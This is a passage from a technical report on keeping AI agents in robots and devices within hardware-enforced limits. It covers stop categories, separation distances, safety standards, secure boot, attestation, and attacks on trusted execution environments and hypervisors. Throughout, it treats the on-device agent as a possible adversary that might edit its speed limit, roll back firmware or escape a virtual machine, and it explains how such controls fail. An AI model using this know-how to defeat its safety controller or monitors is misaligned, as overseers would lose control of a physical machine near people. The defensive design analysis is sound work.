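| 2 | The motors brake the machine and stay powered | The arm stops and keeps holding the cup | The arm could start moving again |

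An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. For a category 1 stop on the home robot, the safety controller would command the drives to brake and start its own timer. Suppose the arm is moving at 0.5 m/s and normally stops within 0.3 seconds, covering 7.5 cm. If a drive fails to brake, the arm travels 15 cm in those 0.3 seconds before the controller removes the torque.

A category 2 stop suits short pauses, such as waiting for someone to walk past. The controller has to keep measuring the arm's speed during the pause and cut the power if it moves, because otherwise the agent could start the arm again.

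### Robots that fall without power

A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly correcting its balance, which takes power. If safe torque off cuts power to its leg motors, the legs go limp and the robot may fall on the person the stop was supposed to protect. A robot that balances on two wheels can fall for the same reason.

A category 2 stop would keep the robot standing, but only while its balancing software works. That software is far more complex than software that compares a speed with a limit. If it runs on the agent's computer, the stop again depends on something the agent may be able to change. The designer can move balancing to a separate processor or have the robot crouch before the power goes off, but crouching takes time that a person standing close may not have in an emergency. For a home robot, a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids the problem.

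ISO, the international standards organisation, is writing ISO 25785-1, a standard for balancing robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* describes them as robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In mid-2026, the standard was still a committee draft under consultation. It must pass further draft stages before publication, and its requirements may change. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

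The draft covers only industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. For other settings, ISO points to standards such as ISO 13482, which covers service robots and is the closest match for a home robot. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a revision of that standard reached its final draft in July 2025.

### How far away the robot must start to stop

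A safety controller that stops the arm when someone approaches has to act before they are within reach. Suppose a person walks towards the home robot at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 0.5 m/s. The controller takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes steadily for 0.3 seconds. The minimum distance is

S = vₚ(tᵣ + t_b) + vᵣtᵣ + ½vᵣt_b

where vₚ and vᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot, tᵣ is the reaction time and t_b is the braking time. The three terms are:

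- **The person's approach:** 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m
- **The arm's movement before it brakes:** 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m
- **The arm's movement while it brakes:** ½ × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075 m

The total is 0.765 m, or about 0.77 m. The person covers most of it, so a slower arm helps mainly by stopping sooner. With the same braking force, the distance changes with the arm's speed as follows:

| Arm speed | Braking time | Minimum distance before margins |
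|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.44 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.77 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.6 s | 1.52 m |

At 0.5 m/s, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time also adds 21 cm. A check that ran only once every 200 ms, like the control program on Hasan and Mohan's rover, could add up to 42 cm.

These distances come from basic mechanics and include no safety margins. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work near people, uses the same three components but adds allowances for how far a hand can reach past the sensor's boundary before detection, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) explains that most of the specification's requirements are now in ISO 10218-2:2025. The 0.77 m figure is a starting point, and a designer should take the exact formula and margins from the 2025 text.

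People at home can also move faster than the assumed walking speed. A child running at 3 m/s would need about 1.33 m of separation instead of 0.77 m. To hand anyone a cup, the robot would need another rule for close contact, such as a limit on how hard the arm can push.

### Performance levels and the failures they count

ISO 13849, a standard for safety-related controls on machinery, grades each safety function from performance level a, the lowest, to e. The numerical part of the grade is the average rate of dangerous failures per hour, according to *Änderung der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers. A dangerous failure is one that could leave people unprotected, such as the controller losing the ability to stop the arm.

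Level d, the usual requirement for industrial robots, allows between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million hours, according to ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, written by a member of the committee that revised the standard. Level e allows a tenth of that rate.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a failure in continuous use | Failures a year among 100,000 robots, each used for 1,000 hours |
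|---|---|---|---|
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 10 to 100 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 1 to 10 |

Most of these failures would injure nobody, because the protection has to be missing at the moment someone needs it.

The rates describe faults in parts, such as a worn relay or a failed transistor. They don't measure how hard the function is to defeat on purpose. If an agent finds a command that switches off the speed limit, that command may work every time and on every robot with the same software. A level e controller with an open network connection could be easier to defeat than a level c controller without one.

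A designer therefore needs separate evidence for each kind of failure. The performance level shows how reliably the speed limit keeps working as parts wear or break. To show that the agent cannot defeat the limit, the designer has to list every connection to the controller and establish that none can be used to change the controller's limits or program.

### A safety channel built from two AI processors

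Simple distance sensors stop a robot for furniture as well as for people. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use cameras instead. Their prototype has two identical, inexpensive processors, each of which detects people independently and can signal a stop.

A language model helped at the design stage by turning the text of ISO 13849 into a distance rule for engineers to check. It takes no part in the running system, which works as follows:

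1. Each processor receives camera images and discards any that are out of date.
2. A small vision model finds the people in the newest image, and a program works out how far they are from the robot.
3. If someone is inside the stop zone, the processor signals a category 1 stop. In a wider warning zone, the robot slows down.
4. Each processor monitors the other through a regular "heartbeat" message and by measuring its voltages. If one fails, the other continues alone while the first restarts.

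Huang and colleagues timed the step from image to decision in three workplace scenes, with one worker in clear view, one partly hidden, and several people at once. The averages were between 35 and 40 ms, and the slowest decision in 10,000 cycles took 58 ms. That would fit within the 0.1 seconds allowed for the home robot, with about 40 ms left for the signal to reach the drives. The team also caused four kinds of fault:

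| Fault | Time to detect it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Lost heartbeat | 52 ms | 40 s |
| Frozen AI accelerator | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| Drop in supply voltage | 38 ms | 40 s |
| Sensor fault | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |

The two-second delay for sensor faults is meant to avoid false alarms from brief disturbances. Someone could walk 3.2 m in that time, so the design relies on the other processor still having a good view.

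Huang and colleagues describe the system as a path towards level d and don't claim certification. The timing results are encouraging but cover very little operation. At 35 ms each, 10,000 cycles last about six minutes, whereas level d concerns failures that happen less than once in a million hours. The slowest time they measured was 58 ms, but slower times are possible.

Their rule also seems to set too short a distance. It multiplies the closing speed by the reaction time, then adds 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. For the home robot this gives about 0.32 m, less than half the earlier result, because it leaves out the 0.48 m the person walks while the arm brakes. A designer could replace the rule without changing the hardware.

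A more basic problem is that both processors run the same kind of vision model. If the model on one processor fails to recognise a child under a blanket, the model on the other may well fail too. The tests measured how quickly the system decided and how it handled broken hardware, but not how often it missed a person.

The team also used a more powerful workstation to try to detect unusual objects and dangerous behaviour. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average scores were 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, and one set of object tests scored 0.45. Detection this unreliable could add a warning but shouldn't decide whether a robot stops.

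### What ISO 10218 requires of industrial robots

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. ISO published a new edition in February 2025, the first since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its installation, including the tool it holds, the task and the protection around it. Nelson Shea, who led the working group, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with just a few in 2011.

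IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists the default performance levels for several functions in Part 2:

- **Emergency stop:** level c. It stops all hazardous functions.
- **Protective stop:** level d. A sensor or other protective device triggers it automatically.
- **Reduced speed:** level d. The limit can be no higher than 0.25 m/s, half of what the home robot's rule allows.

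The emergency stop probably has the lowest level of the three because it is a backup that works only if someone presses it in time. A designer can choose a different level for any function after a more detailed risk assessment.

Weak robots face lighter requirements, usually level b. To qualify, a robot must stay below 10 kg, 0.25 m/s and 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. For stronger robots near people, Part 2 describes three arrangements. A person can guide the arm by hand, the robot can keep its distance as in the calculation above, or the designer can limit force and pressure so that contact doesn't injure anyone. The force and pressure limits depend on whether the person's hand or arm is trapped against a surface or free to move away.

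The 2011 edition required level d with a "category 3" design, in which a single fault doesn't disable the protection. (These design categories are unrelated to the stop categories.) The new edition no longer requires redundancy if the rate of dangerous failures is low enough. ELE Times puts the threshold at 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, slightly below the middle of the level d band. A single channel can meet this threshold if its parts run for an average of 62 years before a dangerous failure and its self-tests catch 90% of such failures.

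ELE Times favours the change, partly because design mistakes are a bigger concern than random breakdowns in complex electronics. A second identical channel doesn't fix a design mistake, but it may still be worth having on a robot with an agent, because if the arm damages one stop circuit, the other still works.

The new edition also requires a cybersecurity risk assessment, which begins to address deliberate attacks. But this assessment is not a test against an agent that runs on the robot and has days to look for weaknesses.

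None of this binds the maker of a home robot. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes service robots and household products from Part 1, and the standard is written for workplaces where everyone present is a working adult. A designer can still use its methods if the design allows for children, visitors and people who haven't read the manual.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Makers have to meet its requirements to sell machinery in the EU, although retailers can keep selling products that were lawfully on the market before that date. The regulation excludes some household appliances that other EU laws cover, so the maker of a home robot would first have to work out which law applies.

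Several of the requirements closely resemble limits on an embodied agent. If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour" and operates with some autonomy, its control system must not make it act "beyond its defined task and movement space". The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For the home robot, this would rule out a speed limit that the agent can edit or that the owner can switch off in an app.

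The controls must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where appropriate to the risks. Prompt injection presumably counts, since it is now well known. An agent acting on its own isn't a third party, but the ban on hazardous changes by the machine would cover much of what it might try.

For stops, the regulation requires the following:

- After a normal stop, the machine cuts the energy supply to the motors. If it has to stop without cutting the power, it must monitor and maintain the stopped state.
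- The emergency stop works in every operating mode. Releasing the button only permits a restart and doesn't cause one.
- A power cut or lost connection must not create a hazard, and neither moving parts nor anything the machine is holding may fall.

The last requirement is hard to meet for a balancing robot or an arm carrying a pan of boiling water. If current technology cannot fully achieve the regulation's objectives, the maker has to come as close as possible.

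Makers also have to protect safety-critical software from corruption. The machine has to record changes to its software, keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years, and keep data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. These records could help an investigator find out whether someone had altered the limit before an accident, but they won't stop an agent.

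According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an independent body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has fully or partly self-evolving behaviour. It is less clear whether this requirement covers a vision model that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. A simple distance sensor with a fixed threshold avoids that question, which is another reason to prefer one for the home robot's speed limit.

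Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The 2026 regulation leaves the January 2027 date unchanged, and a later Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms that date.

On 7 September 2026, the EU recognised the new ISO 10218 as a way for industrial robot makers to show compliance with the old directive, which expires about four months later. ELE Times was unsure whether the standard would need another revision to match the regulation.

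## Starting and updating the device with approved software only

The home robot's safety controller, secure world and secure element all run software, and anyone who can replace that software can remove the limits it enforces. Secure boot is meant to prevent such a replacement, and attestation is meant to reveal it.

### From the key in the chip to the running check

A digital signature uses two matching keys. The maker computes a hash of the software and signs the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret. The device checks the signature with the public key, which can't be used to make signatures. If anyone changes the software, its hash changes and the signature no longer matches.

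Suppose the designer has put a check in the secure world that keeps the robot out of the bedrooms. The robot starts like this:

1. In the factory, the maker burns a hash of its public key into the chip's fuses, which nobody can reset afterwards.
2. When someone switches the robot on, the processor runs code from its read-only memory. This code reads the public key from storage, hashes it and compares the result with the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to check the signature on the first loader, a small program that starts others.
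3. The loader checks and starts the Secure Monitor, the secure world's kernel and the room check.
4. The secure world takes control of its own memory and of the bus to the wheels.
5. A second loader checks and starts Linux, which starts the agent.

Step 4 has to come before step 5, because otherwise the agent could drive into a bedroom before the check was in place.

| Part of the chain | What it proves | What it leaves open |
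|---|---|---|
| Public key matches the fuses | The maker chose this key in the factory | Whether anyone else has the private key |
| Signature matches the software | Someone with the private key approved exactly this file | Whether the file has flaws or is out of date |
| The room check starts before Linux | The check was in control before the agent could act | Whether the check is still intact an hour later |

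Secure boot examines each file once, before it runs. After that, the room check depends on TrustZone to keep other software out of its memory.

The safety controller is a separate computer, so it needs its own chain of checks. Servers have a similar second computer, a management controller that works even when the main processor is off. Binarly (2025), a firmware security company, described a flaw in how Supermicro's controllers authenticated their firmware that could let an attacker install a malicious update. Supermicro issued a fix, but Binarly found a way around it. A similar flaw in other Supermicro products could also let an attacker bypass the root of trust, the component that the controller's other checks rely on. Code that checks updates can have flaws, which is another reason for the robot's safety controller to accept changes only through the connector inside its housing.

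### The attestation exchange

The dedicated computer's owner wants a person to approve every software release. If the release key is on a company server, that server should accept the computer's requests only if the computer has loaded the approval check. The computer contains a trusted platform module, a chip that can record what the computer loads and sign that record.

The recording happens during start-up. Each stage hashes the next piece of software before running it and sends the hash, *h*, to the chip. The chip combines it with the value already in a register, *R*:

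R_new = H(R_old ‖ h)

where H is a hash function and ‖ means that the two values are joined together. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a program that loads late can't erase the record of what loaded before it. The final value depends on every piece of software and on the order in which they loaded.

When the computer asks for access, the exchange goes as follows:

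1. **Fresh challenge.** The server sends a random number that it has never used before. The reply has to include this number, which proves that the report is new and not a copy from before someone altered the software.
2. **Measurement.** The chip reads the register. This value identifies the software that the start-up stages recorded.
3. **Signature.** The chip signs the register and the random number together, using a key that never leaves it. The server follows the chip maker's certificates to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
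4. **Comparison.** The server compares the register with the value it expects from the approved software. A match proves that the recorded software is the approved software, and the server grants access.

A measurement is only as reliable as the start-up stage that took it, since a compromised loader could report the expected hash and then run something else. The signed report also describes only the last start-up, so a computer that has run since March gives the same measurement in June, whatever has happened in its memory. The signature can be trusted only while attackers can't physically extract the key or forge reports, as they did through an attack called Mior.

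The owner also has to keep the expected values up to date, because every update changes the final register value. A server that doesn't have the new value will lock out a properly updated computer. If it still accepts the old value, it will also let in computers that have the flaws the update fixed.

### Connections that end at another machine

A client can receive a genuine attestation report from one machine while its connection leads to another. Many services combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, so that a client can check a server's software before sending it private data. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that attackers can divert such a connection to a compromised machine without the client noticing, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The client verifies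 the legitimate server but encrypts its data for the compromised one.

The usual defence is to tie the report to the connection cryptographically. The researchers tested seven ways of doing this, and none prevented the attack. The problem affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast, and is publicly listed as a high-severity vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697. According to SC Media, it arises because the protocol focuses on whether software is intact, not on where the server is. A working group at the IETF, which writes internet standards, is adding formal verification to its work on these connections.

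The home robot's purchase limit is less exposed to this. The bank relies on the secure element's signature, which covers the shop and the amount, so a diverted connection might reveal or block a payment but couldn't change it. The risk is greater for designs that send out secrets once a report passes. AgenTEE, the system that splits an agent across several protected machines, releases model weights and prompts this way, so anyone deploying it should check whether its connections have the same weakness.

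A bank could also register the robot's own key during setup and accept only reports signed with that key. A valid report would then identify that particular robot, rather than any genuine device with the right software, but only while the key stays inside the robot.

### An 18-year-old flaw in approved firmware

Neither secure boot nor attestation shows that the approved software is free of flaws. Microsoft, for example, has reported vulnerabilities in GRUB2, a common Linux bootloader, and in U-Boot and Barebox, which many embedded devices use. A loader with such a flaw can still have a valid signature, because the signature only shows who approved it.

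A more serious case, the flaw CVE-2026-97631, became public in October 2026. It is in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use to build UEFI firmware, the first software that a modern PC or server runs. The flaw is in the part that loads an operating system over a network, which companies use to set up many servers at once. AI models at Google and Anthropic found it independently.

| Date | Event |
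|---|---|
| April 2008 | The faulty code enters EDK II |
| May 2026 | Google's firmware security team finds the flaw with a review system built on its Gemini models |
| Early September | An unreleased Anthropic research model finds it from the code alone |
| 15 October | TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, adds a fix to the code |
| 22 October | TianoCore publishes an advisory and rates the flaw 9.5 out of 10 for severity |
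| 11 to 13 November | The server maker HPE builds fixed firmware for several product lines |
| Late November | The fix appears in a stable release of EDK II |

Google's team showed in a laboratory that the flaw could defeat Secure Boot, the UEFI version of secure boot. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) quotes Google's technical analysis, in which the engineer Dan Holmes-Mitra wrote that the firmware "booted an unsigned OS image without complaint". Secure Boot was still on and the firmware was genuine, but the attack had taken over the code that checks signatures.

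An attacker needs no password but must be on the same local network as the machine. The machine must also be starting over a network, which exposes it for between a few seconds and a few minutes, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*. The attack is certain to crash the machine and stop it from starting, but to run code on it, the attacker must also know which build of the firmware it uses.

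The first dated firmware fix for physical servers was HPE's build of 11 November, 164 to 194 days after the first discovery in May. The count is a range because the exact day of the discovery is missing. Most of the wait came before TianoCore added the fix to the shared code, 27 days before the date of HPE's build.

According to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), the fix could take months to reach machines in use. Anthropic estimates that critical UEFI fixes in general take 6 to 12 months or more, ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports. Reyes (2026) explains in *AI found 18-year-old EDK II flaw that can bypass Secure Boot* that each hardware maker has to build, test and sign firmware for each model, and then operators have to install it. Supermicro offers the fix for many of its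 older boards only on request.

The severity score overstates the danger to most on-device agents. A dedicated computer that starts from its own disk isn't exposed, and its owner can turn off network start-up. As of early December, ThreatRoundup reported no known attacks outside the laboratory, although exploit code was public.

Faisal, citing Anthropic, reports that maintainers had revised the flawed code four times and that auditors and automated tests had examined it without finding the flaw. The package that contains the code has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in January 2024 researchers disclosed nine other flaws in it. Anthropic also warns that other people with similar AI tools could have found the flaw. A designer can't review all of this code, but can choose start-up software that leaves out features the device never uses, such as network start-up on a home robot.

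### Old versions with valid signatures

Fixing a flaw in software doesn't invalidate the maker's signature on the flawed version. If version 8 of the robot's room check repairs a flaw in version 7, a robot that checks only signatures will still accept version 7. Reinstalling a flawed old version is called a rollback attack.

Trail of Bits' *Exploiting zero days in abandoned hardware* (2025) describes an attack on the update process of an abandoned device from the security company Bitdefender. The device checked update signatures, but Bitdefender had also distributed old firmware images for it. PCs have had a similar problem. Ars Technica's *Microsoft’s Secure Boot has been broken for a decade* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the security firm ESET identified 11 defective start-up programs that still carried Microsoft's signature, at least one of which dated from 2013. Novice hackers could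 have used them to get around Secure Boot completely.

To prevent rollback, the maker puts a version number inside the signed part of each update, and the device stores the lowest version it will accept. At start-up, it applies a second test:

version of the software ≥ lowest accepted version

After the robot moves to version 8, it raises its stored minimum version number from 7 to 8 and refuses version 7 from then on. The number must never go down, so the designer has to keep it in fuses or a security chip, where the main operating system can't lower it.

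It is difficult to decide when to raise the minimum version number. If version 8 makes the robot drop things, the owner will want version 7 back. Many devices keep two copies of their software, install the update over the inactive one and return to the other if the new version fails to start. The robot could run version 8 for a few days before raising the number, but it would remain open to rollback during that time. The maker can also leave the number unchanged for updates that fix no security flaw.

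### Withdrawing trust from software and keys

The firmware in PCs and servers can also reject particular programs, using a list of forbidden software that it checks before accepting a signature. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) recommends updating this list to block several flawed programs that hardware vendors had signed. A machine that trusts one of those vendors will keep accepting that vendor's flawed programs until it receives the new list. Fadilpašić's *Experts find attackers can exploit decades-old UEFI flaws to gain access* (2026) reports that the programs ESET found are now on such a list too.

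This withdrawal, called revocation, has to reach every device. A robot that stays offline never receives the new list, and an agent that controls the operating system might block it. Revocation is easier to enforce at a server, which can stop accepting attestation reports that show the old software. The company server in the earlier example could refuse release requests from an outdated computer the same day.

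A leaked signing key does more damage than a flawed program, because whoever has it can sign new malicious software. SecurityWeek describes such a case, known as PKfail. The firmware supplier AMI provided a default key that was never meant for finished products, but several large computer makers failed to replace it, and it later leaked. The leaked key could have let an attacker with access to an affected machine get malicious start-up code past Secure Boot. The security firm Binarly found hundreds of affected models from makers including Dell, HP and Lenovo.

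Revoking a key also blocks all the good software it signed, so the maker first has to distribute replacements with a new signature. If the leaked key is the one in the chip's fuses, no update can change it. The designer can prepare for this by storing hashes of several public keys in the factory, each with a fuse that marks it as revoked. It also helps to use the permanent key only to approve other keys, which then sign the updates. The maker can then keep the permanent key offline, where a thief is less likely to get it, and replace one of the other keys if it leaks.

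### Devices past their support date

Secure boot also blocks repairs by outsiders. Once the maker stops signing updates, nobody else can install a fix for a flaw in the protected software, even if the fix is public.

Binarly (2024) reported a flaw in an Intel server product that was almost six years old. Intel replied that the product had reached end of life and would receive no more firmware updates. Products still under support can go without fixes too. TechNadu's *Decade-Old Pixie Dust Exploit Risk Persists in Modern Wireless Firmware, Report Says* covers an analysis of 24 routers and other wireless devices with a flaw that became public in 2014. Only four received a fix, on average more than nine years later, and 13 others were still supported but had no fix.

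A buyer should therefore ask how long the maker will support the robot and what happens afterwards. When support ends, the bank can stop accepting the robot's payments, and the owner loses only a convenience. But the speed limit has to work for as long as anyone uses the robot, which is another reason to put it in a fixed circuit or a very small program that is less likely to need a fix. No update, good or bad, can change a fixed circuit, so the designer has to get it right before the robot goes on sale.

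### Signature schemes that can't be changed

The code in a chip's read-only memory includes the method for checking signatures. Many devices use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the private key for either from the public key. Someone with such a computer could sign software that every robot of that model would accept.

In August 2024, the US standards agency NIST published standards for two replacement signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. ML-DSA is based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The security of SLH-DSA depends only on a hash function. But a chip can rely on either scheme from the first step of start-up only if its read-only memory contains the code to check that kind of signature.

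A robot sold now might still be in use in 2040. If its read-only memory accepts only elliptic-curve signatures, its secure boot will stop working as a protection once someone can forge them. An update that adds a stronger check to the loader wouldn't help, because anyone who can forge the older signatures can replace the loader.

Secure Boot has already had a weakness caused by relying on a part that cannot be updated. Cybersecurity Help's bulletin *Reliance on Component That is Not Updateable in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026) describes the weakness, which a local administrator could exploit, and rates its severity as low. A patch was available.

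For a new robot, the designer can choose a chip that requires two signatures based on different mathematics, such as ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, so that a forger would have to break both. For a robot already in use, the maker can't change the read-only memory, and can only restrict who can write to the robot's storage and set a date for replacing the main processor. A speed cap in a fixed circuit would keep working in the meantime, because it doesn't depend on a signature.

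## Attacks by software on trusted execution environments

Secure boot loads approved software into a trusted execution environment (TEE), but the TEE must then keep other software out for as long as the device runs. Researchers have repeatedly broken into TEEs using code alone, and an agent that cannot physically tamper with its device could in principle do the same.

How much such an attack matters depends on the privilege an attacker needs first. An ordinary app has very little privilege, and root has full administrator rights over the main operating system. Control of a hypervisor or the start-up firmware gives even more. A designer who assumes that the agent controls the main operating system must expect it to attempt any attack that starts from root.

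### TrustZone flaws from 2013 to 2018

Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, collected 207 reports of flaws in TrustZone software from Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei, Nvidia, Linaro and a few others. The reports date from 2013 to mid-2018, so the individual flaws are no longer current, but researchers have since found similar mistakes.

The public CVE database lists 124 of the flaws. By the survey's counts, 80 of them (65%) were critical or severe, compared with 30% of the 1,647 flaws listed for Linux over the same period. The TEEs had fewer known flaws than Linux because they are vastly smaller. Qualcomm's TEE accounted for 52 of the 53 critical flaws, but Cerdeira and colleagues warn that this doesn't make it the least secure, because Qualcomm may have reported its flaws more diligently.

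Many of the flaws were ordinary programming errors, such as failing to check the size of a request from the normal world. The TEEs also lacked defences that mainstream operating systems already had, such as loading programs at unpredictable places in memory. Some TEEs gave their programs too much access. On Qualcomm's, any program in the secure world could reach the main operating system's memory.

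Some attacks could start without special privileges. The researcher Gal Beniamini showed in 2015 and 2016 that an ordinary Android app could take over the kernel of Qualcomm's TEE by exploiting a series of flaws. An attacker with that control could extract the keys that protected a phone's encrypted storage.

A limit in the secure world therefore depends on the security of the other programs there. Even if the home robot's maker wrote a flawless spending check, an attacker could bypass it through a flaw in a program for playing protected films.

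### Old programs on fully updated phones

There are now many trusted applications, the programs that run in a phone's secure world. In *Spill the TeA*, Busch, Mao and Payer found 187 different ones across Samsung's devices and 106 across Xiaomi's.

The main operating system usually stores the programs that run in the secure world and passes them in when they are needed. An attacker who controls that system can attempt a rollback attack by passing in an old version with a known flaw. The phone needs a version counter to reject the old version.

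In a 2024 study, Busch and colleagues examined 35,541 trusted applications from 1,330 firmware releases by five phone makers. They looked for 37 known flaws and found 2,582 cases in which an attacker could bring back a flawed version of an application. Of these, 265 affected the latest firmware.

They then tried to load outdated trusted applications on four fully patched phones:

| Phone | Outdated applications that loaded | Loaded applications that the researchers could crash |
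|---|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | 5 of 5 | 2 |
| Samsung Galaxy S10 | 7 of 8 | 6 |
| Xiaomi Redmi 9A | 9 of 9 | 7 |
| Xiaomi Redmi Note 11 | 7 of 7 | Not tested, because no flaws in them were public |

The S10 rejected the outdated version of the one application whose version counter Samsung had raised, so the defence works when manufacturers use it. The researchers then took control of an outdated application inside the TEE on both the S10 and the Redmi 9A. Their tests depended on being able to change system files, which normally requires root access.

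Samsung told Busch and colleagues that it prevents such rollbacks on models released after the Galaxy S22 but can't add the protection to the older phones they had reported. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and the chip maker MediaTek had not replied by publication. The researchers concluded that the defence against rollbacks was ineffective across the industry, except on the latest Samsung models.

Raising the counter on only some models can even help attackers, because it suggests that the old version has a serious flaw, and other phones may still accept that version. A maker should therefore raise the counter on every affected model before it publishes the flaw.

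To protect a limit on an agent from rollback attacks, the designer needs a counter for every trusted application that the device will accept, not just for the program that enforces the limit. Applications the maker has stopped using need counters too. Busch and colleagues found one that a Xiaomi phone would still load.

### Full control of a phone's secure world

In December 2025, some of the same researchers presented a more complete attack on a Xiaomi Redmi Note 11S. According to *Not To Be Trusted*, they started with root access and gained the highest privilege level in the secure world. They could then make the phone accept any PIN and copy the keys that protect films from piracy.

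The researchers obtained root access as the phone's owners, through Xiaomi's week-long procedure for developers. A malicious app would have needed a flaw in the Android kernel to get the same access. MediaTek had promptly fixed the first flaw the researchers used in the secure world, but the phone still accepted the unpatched version of the software.

The phone's TEE was built around a microkernel, a very small kernel that leaves most work to separate programs with limited permissions. This should have confined the damage to one program, but that program had badly assigned permissions that gave it a route to all of the phone's memory, including the Secure Monitor's.

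An attack like this could also affect the phone assistant's payment limit, which relies on the TEE to check the owner's fingerprint. The payment key would stay in its chip, but a compromised TEE might report a fingerprint that nobody gave. With a confirmation button connected directly to the secure element, the limit would not depend on the TEE for this check.

Stronger separation inside the secure world would also help. *Towards Trustworthy TrustZone-Assisted TEEs* (Cerdeira, 2024) proposes running trusted operating systems in virtual machines to reduce the effect of TrustZone flaws.

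### Virtual machines that fail to contain the agent

Designs such as KAIROS, which keep the monitor outside the agent's virtual machine, can fail if the agent breaks out. Two flaws in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, became public in autumn 2026 and show that this can happen.

| | Flaw on Arm processors | Flaw on AMD processors |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2026-89775 | CVE-2026-99312 |
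| Public since | 16 September 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| Privilege needed | Control of a virtual machine | Root inside a virtual machine |
| Necessary condition | The host allows nested virtualisation | The host allows nested virtualisation |
| Result | Read and write access to the host kernel's memory | About 127 GB of a cloud server's memory read, and 32 bytes of kernel memory changed on a separate test server |
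| Repair | Linux 6.18.51, 7.2.5 and 7.3-rc1 | Fixed Linux kernels released on 17 November |

Nested virtualisation lets a virtual machine run other virtual machines inside it. On Arm it is experimental and off by default, according to The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026). An agent that writes code and letters has little use for it, and turning it off on the host blocks the reported way of exploiting both flaws.

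Hyunwoo Kim, who reported the Arm flaw, says an attacker could use it to run code on the host. Kim also says a local user could use it to gain root on systems that let anyone create virtual machines, as Red Hat Enterprise Linux does by default. That would matter on a dedicated computer where the agent has only a restricted account, but again only if nested virtualisation is on. By 22 September, nobody had published exploit code or reported an attack.

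The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) describes the AMD flaw as a by-product of an earlier security fix. The flaw stayed in the kernel for almost four years. The Linux kernel's security team scored it 8.8 out of 10, while Red Hat gave it 5.6 in a preliminary assessment, assuming that it could only crash the machine. The cloud provider DigitalOcean had already confirmed that the exploit worked on its servers. A designer who prioritizes patches by severity score alone could easily postpone fixing such a flaw.

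### Mior, Skyfall and AMD's confidential virtual machines

Researchers have studied attacks on confidential virtual machines on servers especially closely, above all those using AMD's SEV-SNP. The attacker controls the host and tries to break into the protected virtual machine. An agent on the dedicated computer would be in the same position if it controlled the hypervisor and the check on its actions ran in a confidential virtual machine.

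*Mior* (2026) presents an attack by a team at ETH Zurich that interferes with SEV-SNP while the server starts up. The hypervisor can then read and change a protected machine's memory and make a malicious machine's attestation report describe harmless software.

The memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). That success rate applies only once the attacker controls the hypervisor and the server's firmware and has an add-in device, such as a graphics card. The team ran all its attempts on one processor, with firmware it had modified itself.

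Skyfall, an attack from a team at ETH Zurich and Google, exposes less. It recovered some of a protected machine's internal processor state and the key to its encrypted disk, but it can read only limited parts of the machine's memory and can't change anything. The researchers altered the test machine to make the disk key easier to catch, though they say a real attacker could recover it without this change. *SKYFALL* reports that the attack can also recover some of AMD's internal processor code and data from a protected mode that the firmware uses.

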